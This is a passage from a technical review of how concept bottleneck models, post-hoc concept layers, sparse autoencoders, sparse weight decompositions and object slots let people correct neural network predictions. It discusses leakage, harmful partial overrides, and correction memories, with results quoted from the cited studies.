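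On the skin images, overriding concepts raised the average error in models trained sequentially or jointly, regardless of the rule used to choose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspected that the concept list was too short and that the models had made up for this through leakage.

### Why joint training invites leakage

Training requires each concept value to predict its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider this a basic design flaw. In the worst case, a single concept value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

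Using a concept value in this way adds very little to a jointly trained model's loss. Suppose a bird has black wings. The usual penalty for predicting this with probability *p* is −ln *p*, which is 0.010 for *p* = 0.99 and 0.051 for *p* = 0.95. Koh and colleagues weight this penalty by λ = 0.01 in their joint model of birds, so moving from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only about 0.0004 to the total loss. If the network outputs 0.99 for crows and 0.95 for blackbirds, the label predictor can learn to use that difference to tell them apart, and the resulting reduction in label error can easily exceed the added penalty. A person would still read both values as "black wings". But when someone confirms the black wings by entering a standard value for "yes", the distinction disappears, and the label predictor may receive a combination of values that did not occur in training.

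In sequential training, the labels don't influence the concept predictor, so nothing trains it to create such a code. The label predictor can still use any extra information in the predicted values. In independent training, the label predictor learns only from true values, so it cannot learn a code. This fits a 2021 finding by Margeloiu and colleagues, cited in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), that joint and sequential training tend to put extra information about the input into the concepts.

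Almudévar and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects. The task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts were poor guides to the answer. The ordinary concept bottleneck model was still right 99.9 percent of the time, while models that actually restricted the label predictor to the listed concepts were right about 25 percent of the time. Nearly all of the ordinary model's apparent skill therefore depended on information that its concepts were not supposed to carry.

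They also measured leakage directly. They trained one classifier to guess an omitted property from the true concepts alone and another to guess it from the true concepts plus the model's internal concept values. The second classifier's advantage over the first measures how much the values reveal beyond their stated meaning. On birds, the concept bottleneck revealed as much about omitted attributes as an ordinary network did. In artificial scenes, the concept values removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, so some leakage occurs even when the information is irrelevant to the task. Overriding several concepts at once sometimes increased the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models.

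### Penalizing the extra information

One remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. This removes small differences, such as between 0.95 and 0.99, but also discards information about how certain the model is. Galliamov and colleagues found that models built this way started with low accuracy and improved slowly over the first few overrides.

Almudévar and colleagues instead added a penalty based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep only what is relevant to a chosen target. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the internal value toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, and training adds random noise that blurs small deviations. Two birds with black wings should then have nearly the same value for that concept. An override sets the value to 3 or −3, so the label predictor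 receives a value close to those it was trained on. In ordinary models, researchers have to choose a number to represent a person's "yes", and they usually pick one near the top of the range seen in training.

The strength of the penalty is a matter of judgment. Before any overrides, the ordinary bottleneck was 77.6 percent accurate at identifying bird species, compared with 78.3 percent with a weak penalty, 77.4 percent with a medium one and 73.5 percent with a strong one. Weak and medium penalties gave the best results after overrides, especially when only some of the concepts had changed. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, overrides worked about equally well with or without the penalty.

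Galliamov and colleagues applied a related penalty to several families of concept models on three sets of images. On the bird images, it raised the accuracy of a standard joint model from 70.8 to about 72.7 percent and cut one leakage score by more than half. With the penalty, accuracy increased steadily as they overrode more groups of concepts, whereas the standard joint model's accuracy dipped partway through. Averaged over all stages of the overrides, accuracy was about 65 percent with the penalty and 54 percent without it. The advantage disappeared when they replaced 64 of the concepts with random noise, so a penalty can't make up for a bad list of concepts.

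It is less clear why their version works. In theory, the penalty should make concepts retain less information about the input, but the researchers found that some of the unpenalized models retained even less. They suggest that those models discarded useful information along with the rest. The practical result is still encouraging, since it held for most of the designs they tried on birds, but it isn't strong evidence that removing information made the overrides reliable.

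### When a correct override produces a wrong answer

An override can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a model has no leakage and two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂. Its label predictor computes the score 3c₁ − 3c₂ and answers "yes" if the score is above 1. For some input, both concepts are present, but the model predicts that both are absent. The table shows what happens as a person corrects these predictions.

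| Concepts overridden | Values (c₁, c₂) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | No (right) |
| c₁ only | (1, 0) | 3 | Yes (wrong) |
| c₂ only | (0, 1) | −3 | No (right) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0 | No (right) |

The two mistakes cancelled each other out, so a person who corrected only c₁ would have made the model's concepts more accurate but its answer wrong.

Retraining the label predictor would not solve this. After the first override, it receives (1, 0), the same values it receives for an input where the first concept really is present and the second really is absent. For that input, "yes" is right. A label predictor that receives only these two values must give both inputs the same answer. To distinguish them, it would need more information, for example from a residual channel, and that creates other problems.

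In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, gave this kind of failure a general definition. Let R(S) be the model's average loss after someone replaces the concepts in a set S with their true values, and R(∅) its average loss with no overrides. The harm of overriding S is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

An override is harmful if η(S) is above zero. Endpoint harm is harm from overriding every listed concept, and partial harm is harm from overriding only some. Partial overrides matter more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and few people will check them all. The definition uses averages, so a set of overrides can count as safe even if it turns some right answers into wrong ones, as in the table.

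Verghese and colleagues, including Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, studied models with a residual channel, which keeps its old value when someone overrides a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga had argued in June 2026 that leakage in such models can be benign under two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the residual channel contains all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack. Localization means that the information about each listed concept sits in that concept's own value. The group proved in its Theorem 1 that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding exactly.

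Their proof constructs a model where this happens. The label is *Y* = *C* + 10*U*, where *C* is a listed concept and *U* is an unlisted one, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model predicts *C* wrongly 1 percent of the time. Its residual channel stores 0 if *U* equals the *predicted* value of *C* and 1 if the two differ, rather than *U* itself.

The label predictor can always compute *U* from the predicted concept and the residual together. Its only errors come from wrong predictions of *C*, each of which puts the answer off by 1. If a person corrects *C* in these cases, the residual still depends on the old prediction, so the label predictor computes the wrong *U* and the answer is off by 10. The average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Replacing 10 with a larger number increases the harm.

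The theorem shows what can happen but doesn't establish what usually happens. It covers the case where all the listed concepts are overridden, the residual stays fixed, and sufficiency is only approximate. In the construction, a model with exact sufficiency would make no concept errors to correct.

### Training for partial corrections

Verghese and colleagues first measured how common such harm is on artificial data with five listed concepts and two to fifteen unlisted ones. They tested all 32 combinations of overrides and all 120 orders in which the five overrides could be made. With ordinary training, 84 percent of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. Harmful orders were more common when the label depended more on unlisted concepts.

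An existing remedy is to train the model to give the right answer after someone has overridden every concept. This prevents endpoint harm but places no constraint on the states in between. In the two-concept example above, the fully corrected model already answers correctly, so this objective finds nothing to fix. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a monotonic objective, which penalizes any single override that makes the answer worse:

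penalty = max(0, loss after one more override − loss before it)

During training, the program overrides a random number of concepts, then one more, and applies the penalty to that last step. Of the four possible steps in the two-concept example, it would penalize only overriding c₁ first. The objective can adjust only the label predictor and the residual channel. If it could also adjust the concept predictions, the model could reduce the penalty by making them less accurate.

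For a realistic test, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird data, this time labeled by image instead of by species. For each set they trained three models and tried 512 random orders of overrides. Training on the fully corrected state alone changed the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so a complete set of corrections now helped on average. Even so, 91.2 percent of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic objective lowered this to 51.4 percent, and species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

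The 91.2 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because any increase in average loss counts as harm, however small. The worst partial harm averaged 0.0054 before the monotonic objective and 0.0004 after it. Still, half of the orders were harmful at some point, so users can't be sure that each correct override will help. The tests also applied overrides in random order, whereas a person would probably start with the concepts that looked most important or most doubtful.

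Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address the frozen residual directly. Their model treats concepts and residual values as correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution. When someone overrides a concept, the model updates the residual to the value it should expect given the correction. For one concept and one residual value, the rule is

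new residual = old residual + (covariance / concept variance) × change in the concept

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, an override that moves the concept by 2 moves the residual by 1. The same rule updates other concepts, so correcting a bird's breast colour can also change the prediction for its underparts. Marcou and colleagues report that their model is more accurate than competing models when the concept list is incomplete, and that overrides still work. But if the learned correlation between two concepts is misleading for a particular bird, correcting one could make the prediction for the other worse.

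### Overrides by fallible people

All of these experiments use the dataset's labels in place of a person's corrections, so the simulated person never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues thought a radiologist working with their model might outperform either one alone, because most of the true concept values for the X-rays came from a single radiologist rather than a panel. They added that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

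Who can supply a correction depends on the concept. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses chest X-rays with 13 concepts. A layperson could recognize some of them, such as a fracture or a medical device on the patient. Identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and other concepts need a radiologist. Overriding a concept takes little compute, but it may require the same expert whose time the model was meant to save.

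People also have to deal with concepts they cannot see. When a bird's wings were hidden, some researchers had entered "no" for every wing colour. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on images where the model had predicted every concept correctly, so overrides should have changed nothing. As they overrode more concepts, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A usable system therefore needs a way for people to answer "not visible" without changing the prediction.

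Labeling every bird with its species' most common attributes causes a related problem. Most black terns in the bird data have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that a model trained on these labels tended to identify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly predicted black underparts. Correcting the concept to white could therefore make a right answer wrong, while falsely setting it to black helped. The researchers warn of similar effects when the concepts include race or gender.

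Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, deliberately overrode concepts with wrong values as well as right ones. They compared a standard bottleneck, a model that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, and a model trained so that the internal features supporting a concept form a coherent group. The third model gained more from correct overrides than the vector model, but also lost more from incorrect ones. Each model was trained only once, but the result is what one should expect, because an override can have a large effect only if the answer depends on the concept, and that dependence makes incorrect overrides powerful too.

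### Reaching later cases

An ordinary override applies to only one input, so it neither causes errors on other inputs nor fixes them. If a model misreads the same wing pattern in a thousand photographs, someone has to make the correction for each photograph.

In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) added a memory of past corrections. When a person corrects a concept, the system stores the correction with the network's internal encoding of the input. For each new input, it finds the nearest stored encoding and reapplies the associated correction if the distance is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold as high as they could without reducing accuracy on the training data.

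The table compares this memory with fine-tuning the model on the same corrected examples. In the two digit tasks, the concept is the digit and the answer is whether it is odd or even. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and the corrections again came from dataset labels rather than a person.

| Later cases | No correction | Memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the corrected bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
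| Handwritten digits, with few 9s in the training data | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Coloured digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The bird result is weak evidence of transfer, because the later images were the same photographs with changes such as blurring or altered colours. The gain also varied a lot between versions of the test. The digit results are more convincing, because the memory had to apply corrections to new images. The memory worked best for the rare 9s, where the model repeated one specific mistake. For the coloured digits, where the misleading colours affected a large part of the data, fine-tuning worked far better.

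Steinmann and colleagues also tested the memory on a new kind of data, by training a model on handwritten digits and then using it on photographs of house numbers. The model alone was right 51.0 percent of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. With stored corrections from the new photographs, it reached 57.3 percent. On the images that the memory selected for correction, accuracy rose from 39.9 to 60.8 percent. The stored corrections clearly helped, but they did not make up for the model's inability to read house numbers.

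A concept bottleneck can make a model more robust to some shifts in the data even when no one corrects its concepts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. A standard network misidentified 63 percent of the birds, while the concept models misidentified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share each concept, so the concept predictor was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and relied less on the background.

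In the memory, the named concepts determine what a correction contains, but which later inputs receive it depends on distances between encodings in the concept predictor, which is itself a dense network. The method therefore has the same difficulty as GRACE, the codebook of corrections for language models. If the distance threshold is too small, the correction misses inputs that need it, and if it is too large, the system applies the correction to inputs the model already handled correctly.

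The memory can also help a person decide which inputs to check, since inputs that resemble past mistakes are likely to contain new ones. On bird images, asking for overrides on these inputs achieved 75.5 percent of the possible improvement in accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for choosing the images with the least confident answers and 34.3 percent for choosing at random.

The memory's main advantage over fine-tuning is that people can inspect and undo its corrections. A wrong override will affect every later input that the system classifies as similar, but someone can remove it by deleting one entry. This isn't possible with a fine-tuned model because it doesn't store corrections as separate entries.

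## Can a dense model be given the same handles after training?

Concept bottleneck models differ from dense networks in both training and design. Perhaps the concept labels and the training make these models correctable, and routing every answer through the concepts adds little. To find out, researchers have tried to add handles to dense networks after training. A handle is a part that a person can adjust to change one behavior.

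When Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks, they doubted that a standard network could be given editable concepts after training. They fitted linear probes to a standard network's activations, but the probes predicted the concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did (an average correlation with the true values of 0.72, compared with 0.84). They also saw no clear way to edit the activations to change one concept without changing the others.

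### Overriding a concept inside a dense network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a way to do it. They cut a trained network in two at one of its layers. The first part turns an input *x* into activations *z*, and the second part, *g*, turns *z* into an answer. An override then takes three steps:

1. Train a probe. Using a small set of examples with concept labels, fit a function *q* that predicts the concept values from *z*.
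2. Edit the activations. Make a list c′ that contains the person's corrected values and the probe's own predictions for all the other concepts. Then search for new activations z′ that the probe reads as c′ and that lie close to *z*. The search minimizes λ × (mismatch between q(z′) and c′) + (distance from *z* to z′), so a larger λ puts more weight on matching the corrected concepts.
3. Run the second part of the network on z′ to get the new answer.

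Suppose the activations have two dimensions. The probe's score for "fracture" is the first number, and its score for "pneumonia" is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. At (0, 0), both scores are 0, meaning both concepts are absent. Moving to (1, 0) raises fracture to 1 but also raises pneumonia to 0.6. Moving to (1, −0.75) instead raises fracture to 1 and leaves pneumonia at 0, so the procedure can change one concept alone, at least as the probe measures it. However, this move is longer, 1.25 instead of 1, and long moves can produce activations unlike any that the second part was trained on. On artificial data, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 pushed many edited activations outside their usual range.

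### Training the network to respond

Laguna and colleagues call the benefit of such edits intervenability. It is the average drop in the model's loss when someone overrides concepts:

intervenability = E[ L(f(x), y) − L(g(z′), y) ]

Here *y* is the right answer, f(x) is the model's answer before the override, g(z′) is its answer afterwards, and *L* is the loss. The average E covers both the inputs and the overrides that the tester chooses. When the overrides use true concept values, this quantity is the harm that Verghese and colleagues later defined, averaged over sets of concepts and with the sign reversed.

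Fine-tuning can increase this quantity directly, but a network could also increase it by giving worse answers before the override. Laguna and colleagues therefore trained the network only to give right answers after the override. At each step, they overrode a random half of the concepts with their true values and adjusted the second part of the network to reduce the remaining error. They kept the first part and the probe fixed.

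The table compares the original dense network, the same network after this tuning, and a jointly trained concept bottleneck. Each score, measured before any overrides, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Data | Dense | Tuned dense | Concept bottleneck | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete concept list | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 | Tuned network and bottleneck gain about equally; untuned network gains much less |
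| Animal photographs | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | All gain; tuned network ends above the bottleneck |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.879 | 0.873 | Too costly to train | Tuned network does best |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 | Untuned network does not gain; tuned network ends above the bottleneck |

The bottleneck did best where its assumptions held. On the first artificial dataset, the listed concepts fully determined the answer, and the tuned dense network matched the bottleneck but did not beat it. The bottleneck also did very well on the bird dataset, where all birds of a species share the same concept labels. Tuning made the dense network much more responsive there, but visibly lowered its accuracy before overrides. When the researchers hid 90 of the 120 concepts that determined the artificial answers, the dense networks beat the bottleneck, which could not use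 information missing from its list.

The X-ray task was to say whether an image showed any finding, given 13 concepts such as fracture and pneumonia. A confirmed fracture should settle the question, but supplying the true concept values did not improve the untuned network's answers, even though the network encoded the concepts. A linear probe ranked them about as well as the bottleneck did (0.743 and 0.744), though it did worse on a measure that gives more weight to rare positive cases. A network can evidently encode a concept without using it in the way the probe suggests. Tuning largely fixed this, but the link between concepts and answer was easy to learn because the answer follows almost directly from the concepts. The benefit might be smaller for harder medical questions.

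Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned dense networks to predict the concepts, without training them on overrides. On the artificial data, overrides helped these networks less than they helped the network that had not been fine-tuned. Training on overrides did make them more effective, and about 50 labeled examples still gave useful results on the artificial data with complete concepts.

The comparison somewhat favors the dense network, however, because only that network was trained on overrides. Verghese and colleagues showed that similar training makes partial overrides safer in concept models, so a bottleneck trained this way might have matched the dense network on the X-rays. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that architecture matters in its own right. Some of their concept models responded more strongly to overrides than others, which they tentatively attribute to differences in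 how much information bypassed the concepts. They argue that a larger bottleneck would not explain the bigger losses from wrong overrides.

### Adding a concept layer to a finished network

Another option is to keep most of a trained network and replace only its last step. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) took 50 pairs of images for each concept, one image with the concept and one without. They ran these through the trained network and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary represents the concept. A new image gets a score along each concept's direction, and a simple linear layer predicts the label from these scores. The paired images can come from a different dataset than the network's training data. For common concepts, a model that links images and text can instead supply the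 direction from a word such as "stripes".

Converting the models lowered accuracy from 70.1 to 52.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 88.8 to 77.7 percent on CIFAR-10. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the converted models as comparable to the originals on every dataset except CIFAR-100, which understates the loss on CIFAR-10. Adding a residual channel recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 68.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and 87.1 percent on CIFAR-10.

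In return, a person can correct a general rule instead of a single case. In one test, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. Setting the dog-to-table weight to zero stops the model from treating dogs as evidence of a table in all later predictions. Across ten such tests, this pruning raised accuracy only from 65.6 to 68.6 percent, partly because it left the affected class with a lower total score than other classes. Rescaling the remaining positive weights to restore the original total raised accuracy to 75.0 percent. (If "dog" carried 2 out of a total weight of 5, the other weights are multiplied by 5/3.) Fine-tuning on images from the new setting reached 85.9 percent, so pruning with rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without any new images.

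The researchers knew the false clue in those tests. To see whether people could find it, they gave 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers nine models each. For the affected class, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and chose which to remove. They didn't know what had been wrong with the training data or how accurate the model was. They removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the affected class. "Best pruning" selects concepts by checking accuracy in the new setting, which a user normally couldn't do.

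| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Pruning by people | Best pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual channel | 62.0 | 60.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| With residual channel | 64.2 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

All 30 participants improved accuracy on average, though only eight improved every model. This is unusually direct evidence that people can use named concepts to make a lasting correction that transfers. It is weaker evidence about spillover, because accuracy on the affected class would not show whether the model had started mistaking other objects for members of that class. The tests also guaranteed that each model had a false clue to find, and experts in machine learning may be better than other users at spotting one.

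Pruning can miss part of the problem when a model has a residual channel. When the researchers pruned the known clue and rescaled, models without a residual channel gained 9.3 points, but models with one gained only 5.8, probably because the channel still carried information about the dog. In the study with people, though, the two versions gained about the same amount.

Post-hoc bottlenecks were much less useful for correcting individual inputs. In experiments by Laguna and colleagues, overrides on chest X-rays helped slightly, made no difference or did harm, and a residual channel did not make them more effective. A simple layer on top of a dense network can therefore support good general edits but still respond poorly when a radiologist corrects a single image.

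### Moving the correction back into the dense network

The concept layer can also be temporary. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) picked classes that a dense network often confused and fitted a small concept model to imitate the network's answers on them. They removed the concepts that contributed most to the mistakes, then trained the dense network to match the corrected concept model on those classes and to keep its earlier answers on the rest. In one case, a network mistook sword lilies for bougainvillea because of a feature in the center of the flower, and it relied on that feature less after the correction.

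The gains were small, about 1 percentage point on average and 2.64 at most, but the corrected dense networks kept their accuracy advantage over concept models. On birds, correction raised one network's accuracy from 62.4 to 62.7 percent, while a concept bottleneck reached 54.5 percent and a post-hoc bottleneck 58.2 percent. It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right concepts, because removing random concepts produced 8 to 75 percent of the same improvement across six comparisons.

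Converting a model can itself cause spillover. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) inserted a layer into a small language model and retrained the later layers to compensate. The inserted layer describes each activation by its similarity to 100 concepts, then rebuilds the activation from those values alone. With the original classifiers on top, accuracy on three tasks fell by at most 3.1 points, but 1 to 9 percent of the converted models' answers differed from the original's even before any corrections.

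### Looking for handles without labels

All of these methods need someone to name the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for features on its own. It is a small network trained on a dense model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation *v* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction per active feature to produce a reconstruction v̂. In the standard version, training minimizes

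‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes the total size of the feature values. The hope is that each feature will stand for one recognizable property, so that a person can steer the model by changing a single value before decoding.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 such features from an image model in two ways. The first score measured how well each feature's activity matched a named concept. For the second, they set the feature to a high value while a vision-language model processed a blank white image, asked the model what the image showed, and compared its one-word answer with the concept's name. Only 18.8 percent of the features were above average on both scores, and 36.3 percent were below average on both.

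These shares partly reflect the use of the average as the cutoff, since many features would fall below it even if all of them were good. The weak relationship between the two scores is more worrying. By the paper's counts, 49 percent of the more interpretable features were above average at steering, compared with 41 percent of the less interpretable ones, so a clear label is a poor sign that a feature will work as a handle. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a similar gap in language models. Some features do work very well, including those Vetter and colleagues used to suppress emergent misalignment, but people have to find them by testing.

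The autoencoder may also lack a feature for the concept a person wants. Its features covered 96 percent of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 55 and 73 percent of two longer lists related to its own training images. Kulkarni and colleagues deleted more than half of the features and added a supervised layer trained on the missing concepts. This raised the average steering score on one model from 0.198 to 0.261. The surviving original features scored 0.263 and the new concepts 0.231, so the improvement came mainly from discarding bad features. The supervised layer added coverage and clearer meanings.

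### Separating the weights

A permanent correction needs handles in the weights rather than the activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A researcher can switch off each unit separately.

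The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way and then tuned the remaining nonzero values. The new model's prediction loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained with equally sparse weights from the start, and the conversion used less than 1 percent as much text. If sparse connections make models easier to correct, it may be possible to add them to an existing model with little extra training.

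A small editing test by Yan and colleagues was less encouraging. They tried to make GPT-2 favor "down" more strongly over "left" after "The opposite of up is". For a similar effect on that prompt, an edit along one unit's read direction disturbed seven unrelated prompts less than LoRA, a common form of lightweight fine-tuning, did. But an ordinary rank-one edit that used the prompt's own activation, much as ROME does, was even more precise. One prompt is very little evidence, but in this test editing the extracted unit worked no better than editing the dense matrix directly.

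Other ways of splitting up weights are at an early stage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides weights into simple learned components and suggests that these components will probably allow better editing. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes an alternative, that method has worked only on a four-layer toy model. In larger models, it says, the components are hard to interpret and editing them works poorly.

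In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) offer a reason why such edits may be hard. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the roughly 331 million direct connections, which they call virtual weights, between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. These connections all pass through a shared vector of 256 numbers, so the model cannot set each one independently. For example, the strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. Interference weights are connections like this one, which are useless or harmful side effects of sharing the vector.

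Deleting the 70 percent of virtual weights with the least effect increased the model's loss by only about 0.01. This did not produce a small, readable model, because the helpful virtual weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters. The deletions are also possible only in the expanded description. To remove the connection from "IN" to "utions" in the real model, someone would have to change how "IN" writes to the shared vector, which alters its effect on other outputs, or how the model reads "utions" from that vector, which alters the effect of other tokens.

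Built-in structure has no clear advantage over a dense network tuned on a modest number of labeled examples for overriding a known concept on one input, especially when the concept list is incomplete. The case for it is stronger for permanent edits, because a person could delete one connection and keep the rest if the model stored them separately. A dense model's shared parameters generally prevent this.

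## Do object slots let one object be corrected without disturbing the rest?

A slot model represents each object in a scene with its own vector, though the objects still share the model's parameters. A person could therefore, in principle, change one object's vector without changing the others. Whether this works depends on how well the slots match the objects and on how the rest of the model uses them.

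### How slots divide a scene

The best-known method is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It can learn from pictures alone, without labels showing where the objects are.

1. Encode the picture. A network turns it into a grid of feature vectors, each marked with its position.
2. Start the slots. The program draws each slot's starting values at random from the same learned distribution, so no slot belongs to a particular kind of object.
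3. Let the slots compete. Each feature *i* gets a score Mᵢⱼ for how well it matches slot *j*. A softmax over the slots turns these scores into shares that add up to 1: shareᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
4. Update the slots. Each slot takes the average of all the features, weighted by its shares, and a small network combines this average with the slot's previous value. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
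5. Decode the slots. A second network turns each slot separately into a full-sized picture and a mask, which has one score per pixel. Another softmax over the slots turns the mask scores into weights, and the weighted sum of the pictures is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts all of these networks until the reconstruction resembles the original picture. The competition in step 3 pushes the slots to take different features. If a feature scores 3, 1 and 0 for three slots, the first slot gets 84 percent of it, the second 11 percent and the third 4 percent. In standard attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 across the features instead, so all three slots could concentrate on the same feature.

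### Replacing, deleting or altering a slot

To correct an object, a person changes its slot after step 4 and runs the decoder again. The person can replace the slot with one from another picture, delete it, or alter its values. The formula for a pixel shows how far such a change can spread. If slot *j* has weight mⱼ at a pixel and its own picture has colour cⱼ there, then

pixel colour = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_K c_K

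If the edit changes the colour of slot *j* but not its mask, the pixel changes by mⱼ times the change in cⱼ. For example, if a car's slot has a mask weight of 0.01 on a neighbouring tree, and the edit changes the car's colour by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tree's colour changes by only 0.005. The weight has the same role as the overlap between two keys in the Sydney example, and it stays close to zero outside the object when the scene is divided cleanly.

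Deleting a slot is riskier. The remaining weights have to add up to 1 again, so the program divides each of them by 1 − mⱼ, where mⱼ is the deleted slot's weight. This hardly changes the tree, where the car's slot had little weight. Where the car was, its slot may have had a weight of 0.98, so the other slots' combined weight rises from 0.02 to 1. The new picture shows whatever those slots contain at that spot. Training barely constrained this content because it had so little influence on the reconstruction, so the gap may fill with a plausible road or with nonsense.

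Altering a single property is harder still, because a standard slot is a small dense vector with no entry labeled "colour" or "size". A change meant for one property can therefore affect another property of the same object. *GeoCo-SAVi* (2026) aims to make slots explicitly editable. Its editing test uses 250 videos of 24 frames each, moving each object's slot in four directions and rescaling it to five sizes. The editing score measures how well the result follows the command, which is the first test of a good correction. Measuring spillover would also require comparing the other objects before and after each edit.

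Such direct measurements are scarce for slots. For ordinary image-editing models, *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) reports spillover rates from 3.49 to 11.12 percent, which are only a rough benchmark for slots. It also warns against suppressing every change outside the edited region, because some of these changes keep the picture consistent. In the model with the lowest rate, 40.5 percent of the spillover affected distant but related parts of the picture. Slots could miss such related changes. For example, if someone recolours a lamp and another slot holds its reflection in a window, the reflection keeps the old colour.

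A slot edit also lasts only for the current picture. Because the slots start at random, the third slot might hold a car in one picture and a tree in the next, so reapplying a stored correction would require finding the slot that holds the car. A change to the decoder's weights would last, but all slots use the same decoder, so it could affect every object.

### When slots don't match objects

Editing a slot changes exactly one object only if the slot represents all of that object and nothing else. If a slot represents two objects, deleting it removes both. If an object is split across two slots, deleting one may leave part of the object behind.

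Locatello and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which checks pairs of pixels to see whether the model groups those from the same object together and separates those from different objects. A perfect division scores 100 and a random one about 0. Merging objects and splitting them both lower the score, but by different amounts, so the score is not a count of the objects the model got wrong. In a scene with two equally large objects, for example, merging them gives 0, while splitting one of them in half gives about 75.

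On three sets of simple artificial scenes, slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5, though the last figure excludes one failed training run. A network that produced slots without the competition scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Slot attention must therefore have rarely split or merged objects in the first and third sets. But the measure ignores background pixels, so a slot could score 100 even if it included a strip of the floor around its object, and moving the object would also move the strip.

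*Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation* (2023) shows edited scenes with a "bleeding problem" when the slots come from the original method. It also shows objects at similar depths overlapping unnaturally. High segmentation scores therefore don't guarantee clean edits.

Natural images are harder to divide into objects. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, attribute this partly to a lack of high-level information about what objects are. They argue that existing slot methods depend too much on low-level features and have a limited ability to represent contours and shapes. A sharp shadow could then get its own slot, or two similar objects that touch could share one.

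DINOSAUR, a slot model for more realistic images, trains its slots to reconstruct the features that a large pretrained vision network computes from an image, rather than the image itself (*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2026). This gives the slots access to higher-level information, but an edited slot then decodes to features instead of a picture, so a person can't check whether the edit worked just by looking at the result.

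### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The fullest example of an object-level correction comes from game-playing agents. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding actions that raised the score.

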